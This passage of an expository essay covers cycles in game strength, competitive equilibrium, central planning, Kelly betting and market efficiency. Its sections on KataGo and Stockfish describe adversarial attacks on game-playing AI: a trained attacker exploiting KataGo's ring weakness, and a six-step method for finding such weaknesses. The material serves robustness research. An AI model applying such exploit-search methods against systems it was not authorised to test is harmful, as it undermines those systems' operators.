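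The top should narrow in a game like chess or Go because a perfect strategy there doesn't need to randomise. No strategy beats it over a pair of games with sides swapped, so it can't be part of a cycle. This argument fails in games where the best strategy has to be randomised, such as Blotto, in which players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Any fixed division loses to some other division, and Czarnecki and colleagues found that the cycles in Blotto keep growing as skill increases.

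Their other evidence comes from samples of programs playing nine game variants. For most variants, they created about 1,000 programs by varying how far standard search methods looked ahead, and included some programs that tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of these programs. The programs used in that equilibrium formed the top group. They removed this group and repeated the process with the remaining programs to form the lower groups. The groups were largest at medium strength.

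We can conclude little about KataGo from this evidence. The Go boards were 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, while the original ring attack wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The samples also contained no programs trained to beat one particular opponent. The data for the video game *StarCraft II* came from 900 programs produced while training DeepMind's AlphaStar, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the shape partly reflects the training method. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of cyclic relations correlated strongly with strength in the AlphaStar data, but not in Hex.

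Wang and colleagues say their results are in tension with the spinning top. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats an amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the grouping method is applied to just these three players, the equilibrium uses all of them, so the method puts the attacker, a novice-level bot, in the same top group as KataGo.

The account could still be right if KataGo, though better than every human, is far from perfect play. But then the narrowing doesn't protect a program that is merely superhuman, and nobody knows how much stronger a Go program would have to be for the narrowing to protect it.

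### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

The blog post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a chess example in which the program's blind spot matters much less. In a contrived position, White has extra pieces but no way to break through Black's defences, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. Chess players call this a fortress. A human can see that White will never make progress, but Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning until its search gets close enough to the draw under the 50-move rule. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better.

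The blogger concludes that Stockfish beats every human anyway, and that an AI system likewise might not need to surpass people at everything to win a conflict with them. The claim about chess is well supported. To benefit from the error, a human has to reach a fortress against an opponent who is better in almost every other position, and would then only draw.

One commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in self-play games, and that detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. This policy is sensible if the aim is to win more games, but it can leave an error uncorrected for years if both copies of the program share it and it rarely affects their games.

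Finding a position that a program misjudges is only the first step toward beating it. KataGo's weakness is serious because an opponent can create the ring in almost every game and wins the game when the attack works.

### How to search for a weakness

Researchers can calculate exact best responses in small games, as in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), but in a game like Go the search has to be less complete:

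1. Get a copy of the program and fix its version and settings, including how much it searches.
2. Try simple attacks written by hand, such as mirroring the opponent's moves.
3. Train an attacker against the frozen copy, starting with weakened versions so that it wins often enough to learn.
4. Look for bad situations as well as good opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for starting situations that the program handles badly and needs no training.
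5. Block whatever attack turns up, and search again. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the early pass.
6. Check whether the attack still works when the program searches more, and whether a person can carry it out.

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained attacker eventually won more than half its games against programs produced by every method tested, including methods designed to make them robust. So none of those programs was playing an equilibrium strategy.

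Failing to find a weakness is harder to interpret than finding one. Hand-written attacks hardly ever beat the patched KataGo, even when it played without search, but a trained attacker later beat it every time. That attacker struggled against versions that used search until it had completed nearly 500 million of its 545 million training steps. If the researchers had stopped training a little earlier, they might have concluded that search was a good defence.

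An attacker can also stop improving before it finds its opponent's weaknesses. In the nine-round experiment, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did poorly. The final attacker beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had stopped improving.

A failed search for weaknesses is more informative when the same method finds weaknesses in other players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, the attackers won about 1 point a round against an early version of Solly and steadily less against later ones. This is reasonable evidence that Solly became harder to exploit, at least for attackers of that kind, but it doesn't show how much a better attacker could win.

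A report of a failed search is therefore more useful if it includes which methods the searchers used, how much computation they used, and whether they had a copy of the program to practise on. A human opponent with fewer resources would probably fail too, unless someone else found the weakness and taught it to them, as happened with KataGo. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had used the ring attack.

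## Finding equilibrium prices in a market

The last check is whether the contest is a market. Both sides can gain from trade, so a market generally has no value that each side can guarantee. Economists instead look for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which every buyer and seller does the best they can and supply meets demand. We can still ask whether such prices exist, whether a program can find them, and how long that would take.

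### A market with two people

In an exchange economy, people trade goods they already own, and nobody produces anything. Suppose Ann owns the only apple and Ben owns the only pear, and they can cut both fruits into pieces. Ann spends half her income on each fruit. Ben spends a quarter of his on apples and the rest on pears. Only the ratio of the prices matters, so we can set the price of an apple at 1 and look for the price of a pear, *p*.

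Ann's income is 1, so she buys half an apple. Ben's income is *p*, so he buys *p*/4 of an apple. There is one apple, so ½ + *p*/4 = 1, and the pear must cost 2. The other half of Ann's income then buys a quarter of the pear, and Ben keeps three quarters, so the supply of pears also equals the demand. Because everyone spends exactly what they earn, the last market always balances when all the others do.

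The definition assumes that people treat prices as fixed, but Ann could do better by raising the price of apples. Ben always trades away a quarter of his pear, however much apple it buys. If Ann offers only a tenth of her apple, she still gets a quarter of the pear and keeps nine tenths of the apple instead of half. She can do this because she is the only seller, not because she reasons well, and a rival with apples to sell would undercut her. Competitive equilibrium therefore describes markets with many small traders better than markets with a few large ones.

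### When equilibrium prices exist

In the 19th century Léon Walras described an economy as a system of equations, but he didn't prove that the equations have a solution. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that they do under fairly general conditions. Their model includes firms, which people own shares in, and treats the same good at two places or dates as two different goods. Leaving out some technical details, an equilibrium exists if:

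1. Firms can shut down, cannot make something from nothing, and cannot run production backwards. If a firm can carry out two production plans, it can also carry out any average of them.
2. Small changes in what people consume make only small differences to how well off they are. There is always something they would prefer to what they have. If they prefer one basket of goods to another, they also prefer any mixture of the two to the worse one.
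3. Everyone starts with some of every good to sell, beyond what they need themselves.

Arrow and Debreu call the last condition "clearly unrealistic". Their second theorem replaces it with a weaker condition, roughly that everyone can supply some type of labour that is always useful.

The proof turns the economy into a game with an extra player who chooses the prices. This player's payoff is the total value of demand minus supply, so the player gains by raising the price of whatever is scarce. Prices determine what each consumer can afford, so the price-setter's choice limits the moves available to consumers. Nash's theorem assumes that each player's available moves don't depend on what the others choose, so Arrow and Debreu had to extend it.

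The conditions about averages and mixtures are called convexity, and without them there may be no equilibrium. Suppose Cara and Dan each own one apple and one pear. Dan only wants the two fruits in equal amounts, so he keeps what he has at any prices. Cara dislikes mixing, so she wants only the cheaper fruit, or only one of the two if their prices are equal. Either way she wants at least two of the same fruit, but Dan is keeping one of each, so no prices give an equilibrium.

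With two people like Cara and two like Dan, equal prices work, because one Cara can take two apples and the other two pears. Non-convex preferences therefore matter less in a large market. Non-convex production can remain a problem even in a large market. Suppose a piece of software costs $1 million to write and nothing to copy. A firm that treated the price as fixed would want to sell unlimited copies at any positive price, and wouldn't write the software at a price of zero. So there is no competitive equilibrium, and real software companies choose their own prices.

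Arrow and Debreu describe another case in which no equilibrium exists, where labour is useful only in combination with something scarce. Suppose ten machines each need one operator, and 15 people want the work at any positive wage. At every positive wage, at least five people can't find work. At a wage of zero, nobody works, but the firms still want ten operators.

### Firms that set their own prices

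Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. Ten customers each want one unit and will pay up to $10. If each firm could serve all ten, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero, as Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883. Francis Edgeworth pointed out that the price need not fall to zero if the firms have limited capacity.

Suppose each firm can serve only eight customers. The cheaper firm sells eight units and the other sells two, and if their prices are equal, they sell five each. A firm whose rival charges $9 can earn almost $72 by charging slightly less, and the rival can then undercut it. But either firm can instead charge $10, sell to the two remaining customers and earn $20. Once the price falls below $2.50, undercutting earns less than 8 × $2.50 = $20, so one firm raises its price to $10. The other then charges just under $10 and the cycle starts again,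 so no pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* describes this pattern as a price war followed by a "relenting phase". *Edgeworth Cycles Revisited* (Doyle, Muehlegger and Samphantharak, 2010) examined daily prices from petrol stations in 115 US cities and found a similar pattern in some markets, where prices jump and then fall in a series of small steps. These cycles were much less common where the market was very concentrated or very fragmented.

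Firms can also reach an equilibrium by randomising, but Glicksberg's theorem doesn't show this, because a firm's profit jumps when its price passes its rival's. Partha Dasgupta and Maskin proved a theorem in 1986 that allows some such jumps. *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms* (Maskin, 1986) explains why the theorem covers firms that choose their prices and output at the same time. Profits jump only when the prices are equal, a firm can avoid losing customers in a tie by charging slightly less, and the jump only moves sales from one firm to the other.

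In the example, each firm can charge less than *p* dollars with probability (8*p* − 20)/(6*p*), for *p* between 2.50 and 10. If one firm charges $5, its rival charges less two thirds of the time. The firm sells two units when its rival is cheaper and eight otherwise, so it sells four on average and brings in $20. Its average revenue is also $20 at every other price in the range, so neither firm gains by changing its strategy.

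Real firms may not behave this way either. Fonseca and Normann (2013) describe an earlier laboratory experiment that found some evidence of randomised pricing, but Edgeworth's cycle explained the data better than any other single theory.

Harold Hotelling's 1929 location model also has no equilibrium without randomising when there are three shops. Customers are spread evenly along a street and go to the nearest shop. With two shops, both choose the middle. With three, an outer shop can always gain customers by moving towards its neighbour, so in equilibrium all three would have to be in the same place. But each would then get a third of the customers, and could get almost half or more by moving slightly to one side.

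*The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1984) describes two equilibria for three shops. In one, each shop picks a point at random between 250 and 750 metres and gets a third of the customers on average. In the other, one shop always chooses the middle and gets about 40%, while the other two randomise and get about 30% each. A shop's share therefore depends partly on which equilibrium the others expect, even if all three owners reason perfectly. The paper adds that owners need not randomise on purpose, because if each relies on their own imperfect market survey, their choices may look random to the others.

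### Calculating the prices

Herbert Scarf published the first general method for approximating equilibrium prices in 1967. It uses the same kind of walk through small triangles that finds a Nash equilibrium. With three goods, each point in the large triangle stands for a set of prices that add up to 1. We mark each corner of a small triangle with a good that has a positive price and whose demand doesn't exceed its supply. There is always such a good, because people can't spend more than they earn. The walk ends in a small triangle with all three marks, where there is no good for which demand noticeably exceeds supply. With many goods, the walk may again take exponentially long.

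Equilibrium prices are much easier to find in some markets. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that if buyers bring money instead of goods, one can often find the equilibrium by dividing the goods so as to maximise a single quantity. To calculate this quantity, we multiply each buyer's budget by the logarithm of how much they value what they receive, then add up the results.

Suppose one apple and one pear are for sale. Finn has $5 and values apples twice as much as pears. Gita has $1 and values them equally. The best division gives Finn the whole apple and the share *y* of the pear that maximizes 5 log(2 + *y*) + log(1 − *y*), which is *y* = ½. The price of each fruit is the rate at which this maximum would grow if there were slightly more of that fruit, which is $4 for the apple and $2 for the pear. At these prices, Finn spends $4 on the apple and $1 on half the pear, and Gita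 buys the other half for $1.

The method works if doubling everything in a basket doubles its value to the buyer. This is true of buyers who want goods in fixed proportions, such as one left shoe for every right shoe (Leontief preferences).

| What traders bring | Preferences | Difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Linear (each extra unit is worth the same) | Feasible |
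| Money | Leontief (fixed proportions) | Feasible |
| Goods | Linear | Feasible |
| Goods | Leontief | PPAD-complete |
| Money or goods | Piecewise-linear (the value of extra units falls in steps) | PPAD-complete |

When buyers have Leontief preferences, equilibrium prices are easy to compute if the buyers bring money and hard if they bring goods, because their income then depends on the prices. Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed in 2006 how to convert a two-player game into a Leontief economy whose equilibrium prices give a Nash equilibrium of the game. Finding those prices is therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of the game.

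### Prices that never settle

Economists often assume that a market finds its own equilibrium, since prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that this can fail even with three people and three goods. Each person owns one unit of one good:

- The first owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts.
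- The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts.
- The third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts.

The only equilibrium has equal prices. Suppose instead that good 1 costs 2 and the others cost 1. The first person has an income of 2 and buys two thirds of a unit each of goods 1 and 2. The second buys half a unit each of goods 2 and 3. The third buys a third of a unit each of goods 3 and 1. Total demand is 1 for good 1, 7/6 for good 2 and 5/6 for good 3. So the price of good 1, which is too high, doesn't change at first, while the price of good 2 rises and the price of good 3 falls.

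If each of the three prices changes at a rate equal to demand minus supply, the sum of their squares and their product both stay constant. When the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 at the equilibrium and less than 1 everywhere else. Prices that start away from the equilibrium therefore keep a product below 1, so they circle the equilibrium and never reach it.

Scarf found further examples with less extreme preferences and concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon". Instability can't occur if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good raises the demand for every other good. Scarf also acknowledged that his rule for changing prices might be wrong. Kumar and Shubik's *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (2004) confirmed that an equilibrium can be unstable under one adjustment rule and stable under another.

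Real traders don't follow Scarf's rule exactly, but their prices can still circle the equilibrium. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports on laboratory markets based on his example, in which people traded with each other in an auction. Average prices circled the equilibrium in the direction the theory predicted, and converged in the versions where it predicted convergence.

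### An economy with no computable equilibrium

Wong and Richter (1999), in *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium*, constructed an exchange economy in which a program can compute everything about the traders, but no program can compute any equilibrium exactly. They started with a computable continuous rule of the kind in Brouwer's theorem, chosen so that no program can compute any point the rule leaves unmoved. They then constructed traders whose combined demand behaves like this rule.

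"Exactly" here means to any requested number of decimal places. *What Can Economists Compute?* (1999), by the same two economists, presents a general method for producing increasingly accurate approximations, but proves that no general method can also determine how large the remaining error is.

This matters little in practice. A program can try finer and finer grids of prices until it finds some at which demand and supply differ by less than, say, a millionth in every market. Such prices exist near any equilibrium where demand changes smoothly with prices. The program can't always tell how far these prices are from an exact equilibrium, but people who want to trade would rarely care.

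### Could a computer plan an economy?

The idea that a powerful enough computer could replace markets is part of a debate that began in 1920. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owns all factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners then can't tell which way of making something is cheaper. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), Mises thought that comparing costs in this way depends on private control and exchange.

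Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves. State-owned firms would treat the prices as fixed and minimise their costs. The planners would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over. In the 1960s he added that a computer could solve the equations directly. His first method is the adjustment rule that fails in Scarf's example, so it is not guaranteed to find equilibrium prices.

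The planning calculation can also produce prices. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich began to develop linear programming as a way to plan production. Suppose a factory has 12 hours of machine time and 12 kilograms of steel. A lamp takes 1 hour and 2 kilograms and is worth $4. A lock takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram and is worth $5. The best plan is to make four of each, worth $36. One more hour of machine time would add $2 to this, and one more kilogram of steel would add $1. If we use these amounts as the prices of machine time and steel, lamps and locks are worth exactly what they cost to make. A hinge that takes 3 hours and 1 kilogram and is worth $6 would cost $7, so a manager who knows only the prices can tell that it isn't worth making.

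McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, notes the irony that people also credit Kantorovich with showing that decentralised production is the most efficient. McAllester considers an economy in which machines do all the work, including management, and asks whether it would be centrally planned or made up of competing AI agents. He assumes the economy's goal is to maximise the value of production at the prices people pay. A central planner would still need a market for consumer goods to learn what people want.

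Kantorovich's method answers Mises's objection only if the planners know what each product is worth and what it takes to make it. If they do, the computation may be manageable. Suppose an economy has 10 million products, each made in one fixed way from about 100 others. A computer can calculate how much of each product is needed for a given set of final goods by starting with those goods, adding the inputs they require, then the inputs for those inputs, and so on. Each round takes about a billion multiplications, so an ordinary computer could do a hundred rounds in a few minutes. Choosing between production methods takes longer, but is still a linear program. Including projects that can't be built in part, such as railways, makes the problem NP-hard in general.

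### Missing information

Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that no single mind ever has all the facts that a plan requires. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) emphasises that many of these facts concern particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine standing idle this week, and often change too quickly for anyone to collect and use them centrally. People in a market don't need to know all these facts. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing why.

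More computing power doesn't make people tell the truth either. Suppose a planner asks Ann and Ben about their preferences and then calculates the equilibrium. If Ben answers honestly, he gets half the apple and three quarters of the pear. If he claims he would spend only an eighth of his income on apples, the planner sets the price of a pear at 4, and Ben still gets half the apple but keeps seven eighths of the pear. Ann did something similar in the market by holding back most of her apple. In a large economy, each person has less to gain from either trick, but a ministry or a large firm could gain a great deal.

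AI could weaken Hayek's objection, because sensors and purchase records already capture many facts that only local people knew in 1945. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that advanced AI might understand better than current institutions what people need and how to meet those needs with the fewest resources. It also suggests that AI tools could support a new form of democratic socialism by giving people a wide range of policy options. These suggestions are speculative, but they address the right problem, which is knowing what people need and what is possible.

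Some information, such as how well a new product will sell or what it will cost to make, doesn't exist until someone tries making and selling it. A planner could run experiments too, but would need a way to decide which ideas to fund and when to give up on them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning methods on a problem where the production methods are fixed, and states that this leaves out the discovery of new knowledge.

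*A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) claims a stronger result, proving within its own axioms that no program can decide, for every economy and policy goal, whether some allocation achieves the goal. As with games, the lack of a program that works for every case doesn't show that planning any particular economy is impossible. The paper doesn't rule out a planner who knows everyone's values and can predict the future.

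### Is it just as hard for the market?

Papadimitriou doubts that a market can reach an equilibrium that the fastest computers can't find, and this doubt applies to equilibrium prices too. A computer with the traders' information could simulate their decisions step by step. If trading reliably reached an equilibrium in a reasonable time, the simulation could find one in a reasonable time too. So anyone who uses PPAD-hardness as an argument against planning should also doubt that markets reach equilibrium. But this reasoning assumes that the computer has the traders' information, and Hayek argued that a central planner wouldn't have it.

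A planner can also have advantages over a market. Prices in Scarf's economy may circle forever, but a computer given the preferences can solve the equations for the equilibrium prices directly. *Globally Unstable Equilibria*, an example from the library of the commercial modelling program GAMS, sets up one of Scarf's unstable economies for a solver to compute the equilibrium this way.

A planner may also not need a competitive equilibrium. An efficient allocation, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off, may be enough. With Leontief preferences, the planner can give each person a weight and use linear programming to maximise the weighted total of their satisfaction. Choosing the weights is a political decision that no algorithm can settle, but once they are chosen, the computation is feasible even when finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-complete. The hard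 part of finding an equilibrium is making sure that each person's share is worth exactly as much as the goods they brought, and a planner who doesn't have to respect existing ownership can ignore that requirement.

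## Judging whether the better forecaster gets richer

Most traders try to predict which way prices will move rather than calculate equilibrium prices. A trader who predicts better than the others has an advantage. How much money the trader makes from it depends on how much they stake and spend, who will trade with them, and how quickly prices react.

### How much to stake

Suppose a gambler has a 55% chance of winning each of a long series of bets at even odds. Staking everything each time gives the highest average wealth, because each bet multiplies the average by 1.1. But after 20 bets the gambler is broke unless every bet won, which happens about once in 156,000 attempts.

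Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The long-run growth rate per bet is therefore

0.55 log(1 + *f*) + 0.45 log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1.

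| Stake (share of wealth) | Growth per bet | Wealth after 550 wins and 450 losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.38% | 43 times the start |
| 10% | 0.50% | 150 times the start |
| 20% | −0.01% | 0.87 times the start |
| 30% | −1.6% | Almost nothing |

At a 20% stake, one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the better forecaster's extra wins don't quite make up for that 4% loss. A worse forecaster who wins only 53% of bets but stakes 6% increases their wealth by 0.18% a bet, and so gets richer than the better one.

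Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) adds that the ratio between their fortunes grows without limit. But getting ahead can take a long time. After 100 bets, the gambler who stakes 10% still has a 31% chance of having less money than at the start.

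The Kelly rule isn't best for everyone. Kelly himself noted that a gambler who can bet only one dollar a week, and can't reinvest his winnings, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* says that economic decisions often don't have a very long horizon, and that the rule maximises expected satisfaction only for people who value money logarithmically. *Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) notes that many investors bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake because they find the full amount too risky. In the example, betting half the Kelly stake keeps three quarters of the growth.

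### Whether accurate traders end up with all the money

Economists have long argued that markets price assets correctly because accurate traders drive out inaccurate ones, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) explains that when traders disagree, the rational ones take money from the others when events the rational traders consider likely occur, and in the long run they are right about which events are likely.

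Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. Before each toss, Hana and Ivan can buy claims that pay $1 on heads and claims that pay $1 on tails. Hana believes the probability of heads is 0.6 and Ivan believes it is 0.5. Both follow Kelly's rule, which here means spending all their wealth on claims, divided according to their own beliefs, so Hana puts 60% on heads and Ivan puts 50%.

They pay the same prices, so heads multiplies Hana's wealth relative to Ivan's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. On average she gains on him at a rate of

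0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.02,

or 2% a round, so his wealth relative to hers halves in about 34 rounds. If Ivan believed 0.55, this would take about 136 rounds. Halving his error makes it take four times as long.

Hana's own wealth grows more slowly than this. If they start with equal wealth, a claim on heads costs 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Her wealth grows by about 0.5% a round at first, but by only 0.02% once she holds 90% of the money and the price has risen to 59 cents. Since she started with half the money, she can at most double her wealth, however well she forecasts.

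Wealth also depends on how much each forecaster saves. If Hana spends 3% of her wealth each round and Ivan spends nothing, she falls behind him by about 1% a round despite her better forecasts.

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes an earlier result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley about traders who all save by the same rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly recommended, eventually own everything. If nobody does this, the most accurate traders don't necessarily win. Sandroni then lets traders choose how much to save, and proves that among traders with the same discount factor (how much they value future consumption relative to present consumption), the accurate ones prosper most.

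*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this to complete markets, where people can buy a claim on every possible outcome. In its model, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. Among traders who learn by updating probabilities, those with fewer unknown quantities to learn have an advantage, as long as the truth is among the possibilities they consider. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis for complete markets, but finds that attitudes to risk also affect who survives in a growing economy.

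Blume and Easley show that selection can fail in incomplete markets. Suppose people can save in a bank account but can't buy insurance against losing their jobs. Somebody who overestimates this risk will save more, and may end up richer than somebody who judges it correctly. The accurate person has no way to bet against the other's mistake.

### Noise traders

Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth, such as rumours or moods. Bradford De Long and colleagues showed how such traders can distort prices in ways rational traders don't eliminate, as *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) recounts. A rational trader who buys a share for $90 because it is worth $100 may have to sell next month, after noise traders have pushed the price down to $80. This risk keeps rational traders from betting enough to correct the price.

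Noise traders can earn more than traders with accurate beliefs. Suppose a share gains 30% or loses 14% each year with equal probability, while cash earns 2%. A cautious trader who knows this keeps half their money in the share and half in cash. An optimist who overestimates the share's prospects puts everything into it. The optimist's wealth typically grows by about 5.7% a year, and the cautious trader's by about 4.4%.

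The optimist earns more by taking a risk that happens to pay well. A much bolder optimist who borrowed to buy more shares could go broke, as in Kelly's example. In models like De Long's, the noise traders create some of the risk themselves, because their changing moods move the price.

### Why an edge shrinks

A market is informationally efficient if its prices reflect the available information. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that no market can be perfectly efficient if information is costly. Suppose researching share prices costs a firm $1 million a year, and the errors in those prices are worth a total of $20 million a year to the firms that find them. If 30 equally good firms split the $20 million, each earns less than it spends on research, and some will stop. If prices contained no errors, no firm would pay for research, and nothing would keep prices accurate. So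 prices must stay wrong enough to pay for the research that corrects them. A firm that forecasts better can take a larger share of the $20 million, but it can't earn more than that from these errors.

A better forecaster also needs someone to trade with. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth anything from $40 to $60, and only its owner knows the value. If a buyer offers $50, the owner accepts only when the share is worth less than that, so the shares the buyer gets are worth $45 on average. If the buyer offers $45, they are worth $42.50 on average. The buyer loses money on average at any price above $40.

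Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the no-trade theorem in 1982. It assumes that traders start with the same beliefs, that they have already made all the trades that benefit everyone, and that everyone knows everyone is rational. New private information then gives them no reason to trade, because an offer to trade reveals that the other side expects to profit. Real people trade because some need cash or want to reduce a risk, and others overrate their judgment. A forecaster can profit from them, but a reputation for always being right would scare many of them away.

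Trading on an edge also moves the price. Kelly noted that heavy betting on a horse lowers its odds at a racetrack, where the winners share all the money staked. He thought something similar probably happens in the stock market.

Suppose people have staked $500 on each of two horses, and a gambler knows that one of them has a 60% chance of winning. A small bet on that horse returns $1.20 on average for each dollar. But a bet of *x* dollars lowers the payout for a win to (1000 + *x*)/(500 + *x*) per dollar. The average profit is highest, about $10, at a stake of $112 and falls to zero at $250, so a gambler with a million dollars can't make more on average from this race than one with $200.

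Investment strategies have similar limits. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund is probably the best-known case of lasting success in trading. It has been closed to outsiders for many years and pays out its profits, presumably because its strategies would earn less on a much larger sum. Competitors can also copy a strategy. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (Maymin, 2010) cites research showing that price patterns tend to weaken substantially after publication.

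### A guarantee that needs no forecast

In 1991 Thomas Cover described the universal portfolio, an investment method with a guarantee that holds however prices move. The guarantee is about how the investor does compared with fixed mixes, which are rebalanced every period to keep each asset's share of wealth constant.

Keeping a fixed mix of assets can make money even when holding any one of them would not. Suppose a share alternately doubles and halves in price. Holding only the share or only cash gains nothing over two periods. An investor who returns to half cash and half shares before each period multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.75, for a total gain of 12.5%.

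Cover's method divides the starting money equally among all possible fixed mixes and never moves money between them. With two assets, after *T* periods the investor has at least 1/(*T* + 1) of the wealth of the best fixed mix, chosen with hindsight. Because *T* + 1 grows slowly compared with exponentially growing wealth, the investor's long-run growth rate is at least as high as that of the best mix.

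The guarantee is weak over a human lifetime. Forty years of daily trading is about 10,000 periods, so the investor could end up with 1/10,001 of the best mix's wealth, which is equivalent to growing about 23 percentage points a year more slowly. Results are usually much better than this. The comparison also leaves out traders who know when to switch. In the example, a trader who knew the pattern would double their money every two periods.

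### Maymin's claim about P and NP

Maymin claims that markets are efficient if and only if P = NP, which means that any problem whose answers are feasible to check is also feasible to solve. He uses "efficient" in the weak sense that nobody can profit by studying past prices.

Maymin considers strategies that buy a share or stay out depending on whether it rose or fell on each of the last *t* days. For one share, the best strategy is easy to find, because a program can check which patterns were usually followed by gains. With many shares and a limited budget, he says, the task becomes the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some of a set of items fit into a bag and are together worth at least a given amount. This problem is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, he argues, investors can't check every strategy as price histories get longer, so they miss profitable patterns.

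To argue in the other direction, he turns a logical formula into orders such as "buy A, buy B or sell C, but only one of these". He argues that an efficient market would find a profitable way to fill the orders, which would solve the formula. He acknowledges that markets didn't offer such orders across different securities.

There are several problems with the argument:

- The knapsack problem is hard only if the items can't be split. An investor who can buy small amounts of each share can simply start with whichever offers the most profit per dollar.
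- Traders often lack data rather than computing power. There are about a million possible patterns of rises and falls over 20 days. At 250 trading days a year, one share would take over 4,000 years to show each of them once, and no amount of computing can tell which patterns in a shorter history are real.
- Maymin has to assume that investors look further back as the price history grows. Otherwise the number of patterns stays fixed.
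- Even if P = NP, markets wouldn't become efficient until somebody found a fast method and used it. Maymin replies that growing computing power would eventually make even a slow method practical, as long as its running time grew as a fixed power of the input.

He also answers an objection about approximation by saying that knowing that 99% of strategies fail isn't enough, because traders would still want to find the remaining 1%. His answer is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the remaining strategies are hard to find.

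His evidence is that a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the amount of price data grew about fourteenfold. The comparison covers only three periods, and much else changed between them.

*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) extends the idea and predicts that AI will make markets more efficient but less competitive. However, a faster machine doesn't change whether P equals NP, so the prediction needs other support.

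*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Weinberger, 2026) suggests asking whether a market is efficient for a trader with given computing abilities. A series of prices can look random to one trader and predictable to another with a more powerful computer. This is a better question to ask about an unusually capable trader, but the answer still depends on how much predictable structure the prices contain.

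### How professional funds do

Professional fund managers are paid to forecast better than the market, but most of them do worse than it. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) compares funds with a suitable index, whose return is roughly what an investor would earn by buying every share in that market. In 2025, 79% of actively managed funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 index, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. According to Indexology Blog's *Measuring the Managers* (2026), there were only three years out of 25 in which a majority of these funds beat the index.

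All these figures come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money when investors choose index funds, but the comparisons are simple. Fees don't explain the whole gap, since the company's *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of institutional accounts invested in large US companies trailed the index in 2025 even before fees.

Funds did better elsewhere in the first half of 2026, when only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds that buy shares in small companies outside the US trailed their indices. Ganti and colleagues suggest that some managers gained by holding shares from outside their benchmark that happened to do well, so these results aren't clear evidence of skill.

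The number of funds makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many funds own similar shares and succeed or fail together, so one year of results is closer to one observation than to hundreds. But 25 years is still a reasonable amount of evidence. If each year were a fair coin toss, the chance of three or fewer good years out of 25 would be about 1 in 13,000.

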